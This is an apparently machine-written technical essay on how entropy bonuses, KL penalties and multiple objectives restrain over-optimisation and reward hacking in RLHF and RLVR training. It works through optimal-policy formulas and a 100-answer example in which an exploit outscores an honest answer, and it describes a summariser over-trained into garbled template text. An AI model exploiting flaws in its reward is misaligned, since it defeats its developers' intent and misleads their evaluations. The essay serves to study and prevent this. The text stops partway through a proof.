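# Entropy bonuses and multiple objectives as restraints on over-optimisation in reinforcement learning

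## Over-optimisation and the two ways of restraining it

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody knows how to write a scoring formula for many of the things people want from a model, such as a good summary or an honest answer, so developers train on a stand-in, the *proxy reward*. At first, the proxy and the result people want (the *true objective*) usually improve together. Beyond some point, the proxy can keep rising while the true objective stalls or falls, and training past that point is *over-optimisation*. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when the model gets its high score by exploiting errors in the proxy at the expense of the true objective.

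Two restraints on over-optimisation are common. An *entropy bonus* is an extra term in the training objective that rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out. The other restraint is to train on several objectives at once, in the hope that each will limit the pursuit of the rest. Discussions of both tend to treat "this keeps the model exploring" and "this keeps the model from exploiting the reward" as the same claim, although a method can do the first and fail completely at the second.

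### A summariser and its score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary and writes one by sampling from that distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The true objective was a summary that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot see it. The team measured this by asking people to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones.

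Human judgments are expensive, so the team used them to train a second model, the *reward model*. From a dataset of about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, it learned to give each summary $y$ of a post $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$, fitted so that the gap between two numbers predicts which summary a person would pick:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

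Here $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person prefers the first summary, and a lead of three points means 95%. A summary's score was the proxy reward. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its usual form in three stages: imitating good examples, learning a reward model from comparisons, and optimising the policy against that reward model.

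The reward model was a good proxy. On news articles, which it had never seen in training, the larger reward model agreed with the labellers about as often as they agreed with one another. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time.

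Some rewards involve no learned model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks a final answer or runs a set of tests. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat such checks as proxies too. This is reasonable, since a correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning.

### What repeated training steps do to the policy

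Most of these systems learn by *policy gradient*. The policy writes some summaries and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline $b$, typically the average score for that post, and what remains is each summary's *advantage*: how much better it did than usual. Finally the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that summaries with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less. In symbols, the direction of the step is

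$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to summary $y$. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training models to reason, takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt: it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four passes a test, that attempt alone gets a positive advantage.

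Repeated gradient steps can push a policy towards certainty even when one output scores only slightly higher than another. Suppose a post has only two possible summaries, A and B, with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$. The policy writes A with probability $p$, and its one parameter is the log-odds of A. Each exact gradient step raises the log-odds by the step size times $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$. If A scores higher, this quantity stays positive until $p$ reaches 1, so every step raises $p$. With a step size of 1 and a score gap of 1, the first two steps raise $p$ from 50% to 56% and then to 62%, and further steps bring it closer to 100%. With a gap a hundred times smaller, $p$ still approaches 100%, but more slowly. For a given gap, the updates are the same whether A scores higher because it is a better summary or because it is three words longer.

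A real policy can spread out before it narrows. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) point out that rewarding an unlikely answer flattens the distribution at first, and that only rewarding an already likely answer sharpens it. They derive the approximate change in spread from a single step, which depends on how far high advantages coincide with high probabilities. Once a policy already favours the answers that score well, the two coincide most of the time and the spread shrinks. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), a language model ends up producing only a small set of top-scoring texts.

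### Goodhart's law and runaway optimisation

The general principle behind over-optimisation comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) cites Marilyn Strathern's better-known version, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally track what students know, but students with a strong enough incentive will also find ways to raise their marks without learning more, such as cheating.

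A decent correlation can fail under heavy optimisation, partly because two quantities that correlate imperfectly over their whole range correlate less at the extremes. Heavy optimisation ends up at those extremes, as *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) notes. Learned rewards have a further weakness. The reward model was trained on summaries from earlier policies, so as the policy changes, the model has to score text unlike anything in its training data. As expected, light optimisation improved the Reddit summariser's summaries, but heavy optimisation eventually made the reward model's scores correlate negatively with human preferences.

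The law describes a tendency, so optimising a proxy does not always end up lowering the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues paired true rewards with imperfect proxies in small simulated environments, mostly grids and random decision problems, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which is common enough to worry about.

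*Runaway optimisation* is a narrower idea than Goodhart's law because it requires a proxy for which more is always better, not just an imperfect one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose use the term for the unbounded maximisation of a proxy "at the expense of everything else", and contrast it with self-regulation in living things. A body needs its temperature within a range, and pushing it past that range harms the body. Summaries also have a useful range of detail, since adding more helps only until the reader might as well read the post. A reward that keeps growing with every added detail has no such limit.

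### Two things called collapse

Researchers use "collapse" to mean two things. One is *entropy collapse*, where the policy loses its randomness and gives nearly the same answer every time. The other is when the policy converges on behaviour that exploits a flaw in the proxy. Plain reward maximisation often causes both, which is probably why people treat them as one.

Entropy puts a number on the first sense only. For a policy choosing among answers $y$, it is

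$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \pi(y)$$

A policy that writes summary A nine times in ten and summary B once in ten has an entropy of $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$, using natural logarithms. An even split gives 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, and a policy that always writes the same summary has entropy zero.

Now swap the two, so that the policy writes A once in ten times and B nine times. The entropy is still 0.325. If A is faithful and B is gibberish that the reward model overrates, the policy has gone from mostly good to mostly bad and its entropy has not moved. *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, does register the change, because it compares the policy with a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

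$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

With the original 90/10 policy as the reference, the swapped policy's KL divergence is $0.1 \ln\tfrac{1}{9} + 0.9 \ln 9 = 1.758$. An improvement of the same size, from mostly gibberish to mostly faithful, would also give 1.758. KL divergence measures distance from the starting point, so it indicates quality only to the extent that the starting point was good.

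The two kinds of collapse can occur independently, so all four combinations are possible. For example, a summariser that produces ten different, faithful summaries of one post in ten runs has kept its entropy and does not exploit its reward.

A near-deterministic policy can also be right. A model that answers 408 every time it has to multiply 17 by 24 has almost no entropy and doesn't need more. Even the summariser did better with less randomness, so Stiennon and colleagues switched off random sampling for their final human evaluations. After the team controlled for length, people still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

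In the same project, the team deliberately over-trained one policy against a reward model, and the result looks like both collapses together. The policy's summaries of posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and a roommate's rent all followed one garbled template, which included the phrase "negatively effecting" and ended with a plea for help. The reference summaries of the same posts were in ordinary English.

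People tend to overlook the remaining combination, a random policy that hacks. If the reward model favours length, a policy could learn to pad every summary with irrelevant sentences, picking different ones each time. Its entropy would be higher than that of a policy that doesn't pad, but every sample would exploit the same flaw. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a milder, related case. Its summarisers copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, but varied which sentences they copied. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by wide margins, and the team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The example shows varied output alongside a possible exploit, but it is imperfect, because variation between articles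 does not establish high entropy on any single article, and copying did keep the summaries accurate.

### The restraints as objectives

With an entropy bonus, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much score the policy should give up for a unit of entropy. The policy stops concentrating when a further gain in score no longer covers the entropy it would lose. That weakens the pull of the proxy, and Karwowski and colleagues used exactly this coefficient as one of their two dials for optimisation pressure, with a lower $\alpha$ meaning more pressure. So there is a real argument that the bonus could help: a policy under less pressure may stop short of the point where the proxy goes wrong. The argument against is that nothing in $H$ depends on which answers are good, as the swapped summaries show.

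With several objectives, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_k(x,y)\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is the *aggregation*, the rule that turns the separate scores into one signal. The simplest choice is a weighted sum. For the summariser, the scores could follow the qualities that Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate separately: coverage of the post, accuracy and coherence. Another candidate appears in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), which uses a classifier that judges whether the source text supports the summary. This restraint works through information that the first proxy lacks. Padding may raise the coverage score, and if it lowers coherence by enough, it stops being worthwhile. If every score shares the same weakness for length, adding more of them changes little.

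RLHF systems usually include a third term, a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from the reference. The summariser's training reward was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model has seen. On average the penalty term equals $\beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, so the first part rewards spread and the second rewards text that the reference policy finds likely. Only the second part depends on which answers the policy favours. When someone credits "entropy regularisation" with preventing reward hacking in an RLHF system, either part may be responsible. *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024), which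 describes a system that explains product recommendations, adds a KL term against reward hacking and a separate entropy term for diversity and exploration.

None of these terms changes the proxy itself, but developers can also correct it. In small summarisation experiments, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that tuning $\beta$ helped, but correcting and retraining the reward model helped more.

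### Where the entropy bonus came from

The idea goes back at least to *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991), which used an early policy-gradient method to search for the highest points of known mathematical functions. One variant included a strategy for maximising entropy, and it did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. The reward was the value of the function itself, so there was no proxy to hack, and the danger was that the search would settle too early on a mediocre peak. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in policy-gradient methods generally, which, left alone, tend to reduce their own randomness and may converge prematurely.

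In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward and entropy jointly over the states it visits, so later methods of this kind also favour actions that lead to states where the agent can remain random. Petrenko and colleagues trace the approach to Ziebart and others in 2008 and Haarnoja and others in 2018. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the purpose of maximum-entropy methods as better exploration under uncertain dynamics. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) added a plain entropy term to its training objective for "discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies", a technique it credits to Williams and Peng.

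The bonus was carried over to language models for largely the same purpose. Ziegler and colleagues listed "the role of an entropy bonus" as one function of their KL term, and keeping the policy where the reward model is valid as another. *Magistral* (2025), which describes training a reasoning model, reports that entropy bonuses are used to encourage exploration and prevent entropy collapse, but that the bonus was dropped because it was unstable.

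## What an entropy bonus and a reference penalty each make optimal

With either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, the training objective has one exact optimal policy. Training would reach it given unlimited steps and a model able to represent any distribution. Real runs stop earlier, but the optimal policy shows the direction in which the objective changes the policy, and for a small set of answers it can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

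### Deriving the two optimal policies

Take a single prompt with $N$ possible answers, and write $R(y)$ for the proxy reward of answer $y$. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[R(y) - \alpha \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Now define a candidate policy that makes each answer's probability proportional to $\exp(R/\alpha)$:

$$G_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

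Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \alpha \log G_\alpha(y) + \alpha \log Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G_\alpha)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so $G_\alpha$ is the unique best policy. As a check, $R(y) - \alpha\log\pi(y)$ has the same value for every answer under $G_\alpha$, so moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another does not increase the objective.

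A KL penalty of strength $\beta$ replaces $\log \pi(y)$ in the objective with $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$. The same steps then give

$$G_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof in a few lines and uses it to show that even when a model cannot represent $G_\beta$, maximising the penalised reward brings the model as close to $G_\beta$ as it can get, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G_\beta)$.

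GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) solve the objective with both an entropy bonus, weighted by $\alpha$, and a KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\exp\big(R(y)/(\alpha+\beta)\big)$. Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty therefore both flattens the reference policy's contribution and weakens the reward's effect.

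### An entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference

Suppose the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, $1/N$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) + \log N = \log N - H(\pi)$$

Since $\log N$ is a constant, penalising this divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) uses a uniform reference this way to reproduce the standard entropy bonus. So a KL penalty pulls the policy towards a trained model, while an entropy bonus pulls it towards a policy that picks uniformly at random from all answers, including gibberish.

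Uniformly random choice is a tolerable reference policy for a robot with six possible moves, but a terrible one for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. If one good text scored 1 and all the others scored 0, the good text would be more likely than all the others combined only if the weight on the entropy bonus, $\alpha$, were below about 0.0009. At that setting, if a flaw in the proxy gave a bad text 0.01 points more than the good one, the bad text would be about 50,000 times as likely. Most prompts have many good answers, which eases the problem, but gibberish texts still vastly outnumber them.

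In practice, developers usually compute the bonus one token at a time, which makes the anchor a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that pulling every token choice towards this anchor yields little benefit and a large bias, because very few tokens are good choices at any given point. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a trained model's distribution became nearly uniform, as this predicts, with many meaningless tokens ranked near the top. Both papers propose computing entropy only over tokens the model already ranks highly, which in effect replaces the uniform anchor with one based on the model's own ranking.

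### One hundred answers, one of them an exploit

An example shows how much the anchor matters. A prompt has 100 possible answers. One is honest and has a proxy reward of 1.0. One is an exploit, a bad answer with an inflated proxy reward of 1.5. The other 98 are useless and score 0. The true objective is for the policy to give the honest answer.

Under an entropy bonus with $\alpha = 1$, the honest answer has weight $e^{1} = 2.72$, the exploit has weight $e^{1.5} = 4.48$, and the 98 useless answers have a combined weight of $98 \times e^0 = 98$. Dividing by the total of 105.2 gives the honest answer a probability of 2.6%, the exploit 4.3%, and the useless answers 93% combined. This policy's entropy is 4.57, very close to the maximum of 4.61, so by that measure it explores almost as widely as possible, but the exploit is still the most likely single answer.

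Lowering $\alpha$ at first makes the honest answer more likely, because it moves probability away from the useless answers. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the honest answer has a probability of 10% and the exploit 54%. The honest answer peaks at 10.3%, when $\alpha$ is about 0.28, and by $\alpha = 0.1$ it has fallen to 0.7%, while the exploit has risen to 99.3%. The exploit is $e^{0.5/\alpha}$ times as likely as the honest answer, so it is more likely at every positive $\alpha$. A stronger bonus brings their probabilities closer only by making the policy more random across all answers.

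Now suppose that a KL penalty replaces the bonus. The reference policy gives the honest answer a probability of 0.5 and the exploit one in a million, and the useless answers share the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, the honest answer has weight $0.5 \times e^{10} = 11{,}013$, the exploit $10^{-6} \times e^{15} = 3.27$, and the useless answers 0.5, so the honest answer gets 99.97% of the probability. The rewards and the coefficient are the same as before, so the whole improvement comes from the reference policy.

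This protection has a limit. The exploit draws level when its extra reward, divided by $\beta$, equals the logarithm of its disadvantage in the reference policy:

$$\beta^* = \frac{1.5 - 1.0}{\ln 0.5 - \ln 10^{-6}} = \frac{0.5}{13.12} \approx 0.038$$

Below that value, the exploit becomes more probable than the honest answer. The change is abrupt, with the honest answer's probability falling from 96% at $\beta = 0.05$ to 3% at $\beta = 0.03$.

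The reference penalty protects much less if the exploit is already common in the reference policy. If the exploit's reference probability is raised to 0.01, leaving 0.49 for the useless answers, the crossover rises to $0.5/\ln 50 \approx 0.13$. At $\beta = 0.1$, which worked well against the rare exploit, the optimal policy now chooses the common one with probability 75%. No $\beta$ raises the honest answer's probability above 88%.

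Each cell below gives the honest answer's probability and then the exploit's.

| Coefficient ($\alpha$ or $\beta$) | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, rare exploit | KL penalty, common exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% / 4.3% | 73.1% / 0.0002% | 71.8% / 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 10.2% / 54.1% | 96.6% / 0.001% | 87.7% / 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% / 99.3% | 99.97% / 0.03% | 25.2% / 74.8% |
| 0.03 | under 0.001% / over 99.99% | 2.8% / 97.2% | under 0.001% / over 99.99% |

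A modest KL penalty suppresses the summariser's garbled template because the template is very rare in ordinary English. But a KL penalty does little to prevent slightly padded summaries, which are not rare.

The crossover depends much more on the size of the proxy's error than on the exploit's rarity. Making the exploit 10,000 times more common multiplied $\beta^*$ by only 3.4, because $\beta^*$ depends on rarity through a logarithm. It is proportional to the reward gap, so doubling the error doubles the $\beta$ that the developer needs. (The theorems about wrong rewards cover how bad this can get when errors have no upper limit.) A developer who knew the exploit's reward and reference probability well enough to calculate $\beta^*$ would presumably fix the reward instead.

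An entropy bonus can make an exploit more likely even when it is combined with a KL penalty. In the rare-exploit example with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, adding a bonus with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the honest answer's share from 99.97% to 92% and raises the exploit's from 0.03% to 1.6%, about 50 times its previous share. The formula for the combined optimum shows that, at a fixed $\beta$, no value of $\alpha$ can reverse the order of two answers. If the exploit is ahead under the KL penalty alone, adding an entropy bonus therefore narrows its lead but leaves it ahead.

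### How small differences in reward become certainty

Calculations like the crossover need only the ratio between two answers, so the constant $Z$ drops out. GX-Chen and colleagues build their analysis on the general form:

$$\log\frac{G_\beta(y_1)}{G_\beta(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

They tested the predicted crossover in a simulation with 100 possible tokens and two high-reward regions, one scoring 0.75 and the other 1.0. The reference policy favoured the lower-scoring region, with log-probabilities of about −4.05 there and −5.95 in the higher-scoring region. The formula puts the crossover at $\beta = 0.25/1.9 \approx 0.132$, and the trained policy did switch regions between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

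If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on their rewards. With a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.001$, a setting that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-scoring answer is $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times more likely. An entropy bonus of the same strength gives the same ratio. A gap of 0.1 may be only noise in a learned reward model, but it is enough that the optimal policy almost never gives the lower-scoring answer.

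*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that KL and entropy terms prevent collapse, because every answer with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum. The proof is correct, but that probability can be $10^{-43}$, and nobody will ever sample an answer that unlikely. For practical purposes, GX-Chen and colleagues therefore have the stronger case.

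When two answers score the same, the reward term cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, at every $\beta$. This is normal in RLVR, where every answer that passes the check scores 1. If 95% of the reference policy's correct answers use one method and 5% use another, lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers rarer but leaves the two methods at 19 to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect, since a good but unusual solution never becomes more likely relative to a familiar one.

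A reference penalty helps against reward hacking because it preserves the starting odds between answers with equal scores. Suppose a faulty test passes both the honest answer and the exploit, giving each a score of 1. If the honest answer started 500,000 times more likely than the exploit, it remains so at the optimum, however small $\beta$ becomes. With an entropy bonus instead, the two would be equally likely. Under the reference penalty, the exploit can overtake the honest answer only if it scores higher, which on a pass/fail test requires the honest answer to fail.

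### Choosing the penalty by its success rate

Pass/fail rewards also give $\beta$ a concrete meaning. If the reference policy passes the check with probability $A$ and the optimal policy with probability $\mu$, Dymetman's formula can be written as

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \log\frac{A}{1-A} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The penalty coefficient thus determines how much the log-odds of passing increase. To reach a 90% pass rate, a developer needs $\beta \approx 0.23$ if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes 50% of the time. Because the same $\beta$ produces different pass rates for different starting models, Dymetman recommends choosing the target pass rate first, then calculating $\beta$ from it, using a batch of samples from the reference policy to estimate $A$.

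As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with every failing answer removed and the passing answers kept in the same proportions to one another. Dymetman calls this the *filtered model*. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is finite and equals $-\log A$, where $A$ is the reference policy's pass rate. For a reference policy that passes one time in ten, the divergence is 2.3. This result looks ideal, because every answer passes and the passing answers are as varied as before.

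Trained models fall well short of this optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and gave full reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. According to the formula, a mild preference should stay mild, and the model should still produce both numbers.

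Dymetman's explanation is that a model may be unable to represent the filtered model but can easily memorise one passing answer. A toy experiment illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 sequences. The policy chose the third token based only on the second, so it could not directly match the third to the first. As $\beta$ fell, the pass rate rose towards 100%, and the entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04, compared with 2.0 for the filtered model. The policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token at $\beta = 0.2$, and 97% on 0, 0, 0 alone at $\beta = 0.1$.

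The limited model explains only part of this. The policy could have spread its probability over all three repeated sequences by copying the previous token each time. It would still have passed every time and would have stayed closer to the reference policy than it did by repeating 0, 0, 0, but gradient ascent missed this better solution. Dymetman also found collapse at small $\beta$ in a model that *could* represent the filtered model, and attributes it to the steep early gain from passing more often. So even when the optimum under a KL penalty is diverse, training can fail to find it.

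### MARA and other ways to keep several answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the optimum itself. Their method, *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA), adjusts rewards so that all good answers end up equally likely. It works on each batch of sampled answers:

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers in the batch, pick as the anchor $z$ the one that the reference policy finds likeliest.
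3. Replace each good answer's reward with $R(z) + \beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Train on the new rewards with the usual KL penalty.

The bonus for unlikely good answers exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference policy, so every good answer has the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\exp(R(z)/\beta)$. The ordinary formula still applies to answers below the threshold.

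On the two-number task, many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still earning full reward. The team also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts against a learned reward model and scored the results with a different, held-out one. Plain training with RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO, reached 15.56 on the training reward and 1.28 on the held-out reward. MARA reached 15.42 and 1.45, or 15.33 and 1.60 with the KL divergence taken in the other direction. The standard errors on the held-out scores are about 0.1, so the gain of 0.17 could be noise, but the gain of 0.32 probably isn't. Most measures of diversity also improved, but semantic variety did not and stayed below that of the untrained model.

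In two drug-design tasks, MARA found a slightly larger number of distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 against 6,569 in one task), but its molecules were not clearly more chemically varied overall.

MARA's guarantee covers every answer that *the proxy* scores as good, including exploits. In the 100-answer example, with a threshold of 1.0 and the reference policy under which the exploit is rare, both the honest answer and the exploit pass. The honest answer becomes the anchor, and the exploit receives a large bonus for being unlikely. Each ends up with about 50% of the probability, at $\beta = 0.1$ and at every smaller value. Under ordinary training, the exploit has 97% at $\beta = 0.03$ and 0.03% at $\beta = 0.1$, so MARA does much better at the first value and much worse at the second. During a real run, the exploit would also have to appear in a batch before it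 could receive the bonus. MARA therefore suits tasks where the proxy is reliable and many answers are right. When the main worry is that the proxy is flawed, MARA removes the part of the KL penalty that protected against exploits.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes the collapse, and that a KL penalty only pushes against that pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. In the 100-answer example, the honest answer would have a probability of 40% and the exploit 60%. The exploit would still be more likely, but only by the ratio of the two rewards.

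Another proposal is to measure distance from the reference policy differently. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that choosing the right divergence can keep RLVR models diverse. The usual alternative is the *forward* divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalises the policy for abandoning answers that the reference policy gives. People often expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it leads to a different optimum,

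$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. They conclude that it does not reliably cover all the good answers either.

The forward penalty has an even worse effect on the rare exploit. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the honest answer a probability of 10% and the exploit 87%, compared with 0.03% for the exploit under the ordinary penalty. This happens because the forward penalty barely discourages answers that the reference policy almost never gives, while the ordinary penalty discourages them strongly. GX-Chen and colleagues, citing work by Tang and Munos, add that GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence by accident. A developer who relies on the penalty to stop strange exploits should therefore check which direction the code computes.

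### The reference policy as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $G_\beta$ as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, a first estimate of how likely each answer is to be the right thing to write. The factor $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example with the rare exploit, the prior odds are 500,000 to 1 in favour of the honest answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reward favours the exploit by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the posterior odds are about 3,400 to 1 for the honest answer. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how far to trust the reward, and below the crossover at 0.038 the faulty reward outweighs the prior.

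On this view, the designer must choose a target distribution before choosing an algorithm to reach it, and either step can fail separately. The reward may be wrong, or training may miss the target, as it did in Dymetman's toy experiment. Korbak and colleagues also use the argument to separate collapse from reward hacking, since plain reward maximisation leads to collapse even when the reward is perfect and exploration is complete. They regard collapse as a failure in itself, partly because a model that keeps a full distribution can express its uncertainty.

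The Bayesian reading has acknowledged gaps. It gives little help with choosing $\beta$, and it does not explain why the expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. It also takes the reward as given.

A common objection is that closeness to the reference policy matters only as a means to an end. If one answer is the best, a model should give it every time, just as a route planner should always return the shortest route. Someone who wants ten different answers can reward variety directly instead of relying on resemblance to web text to produce it. On this view, the penalty is useful because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its drift away from text that the reward model can score accurately.

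Defenders of the prior respond that the objection assumes a reward good enough to optimise fully. They argue that if people can never judge some answers reliably, the knowledge and habits in human writing provide evidence missing from the reward, and the reward model only has to be accurate near that writing. The 100-answer example supports this argument conditionally, because the reference policy helped greatly when it made the exploit rare but much less when the exploit was already common.

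The two positions imply different anchors. If the penalty only needs to slow the policy's change, it can measure distance from a recent version of the policy, which is updated during training. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a shift of this kind. Developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning, and regularisation is now returning for models that use tools, to limit drift from the distribution that produced the training samples. *SAGE* (2026), in its review of earlier work, warns that weakening the anchor to the reference policy often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy.

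Resetting the reference policy to the latest policy after each round limits how far the policy moves per round, but not how far it moves in total. If every round reached its optimum, each would multiply the odds by another $\exp(R/\beta)$, so $k$ rounds at strength $\beta$ would end where a single round at $\beta/k$ ends. With the rare exploit and a cautious $\beta$ of 1, the exploit would overtake the honest answer in round 27. The delay is useful if someone corrects the reward in the meantime.

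## What has been proved about protection from a wrong reward

In the 100-answer example, the exploit and its reward were known. Developers usually don't know where their proxy is wrong, so a useful guarantee has to cover every error of some broad kind. Several such guarantees exist, but each depends on an assumption about the error that developers can only partly check.

### An adversary who changes the reward

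Eysenbach and Levine (2021) make the strongest theoretical case for entropy in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They consider an adversary who sees the policy and then alters the reward, within limits, to minimise the policy's score. They prove that, for any policy that gives every action some probability, the score against this adversary equals the policy's expected reward plus its entropy. Maximising the entropy-regularised objective therefore finds the policy with the best worst-case score.

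For a single prompt, let $\Delta(y)$ be the amount that the adversary subtracts from the reward of answer $y$. With an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, and with the adversary's limit set so that the two sides match exactly, the theorem becomes

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_y \pi(y)\big[R(y)-\Delta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y)R(y) + \alpha H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y e^{\Delta(y)/\alpha}\le 1$$

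The proof is short. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

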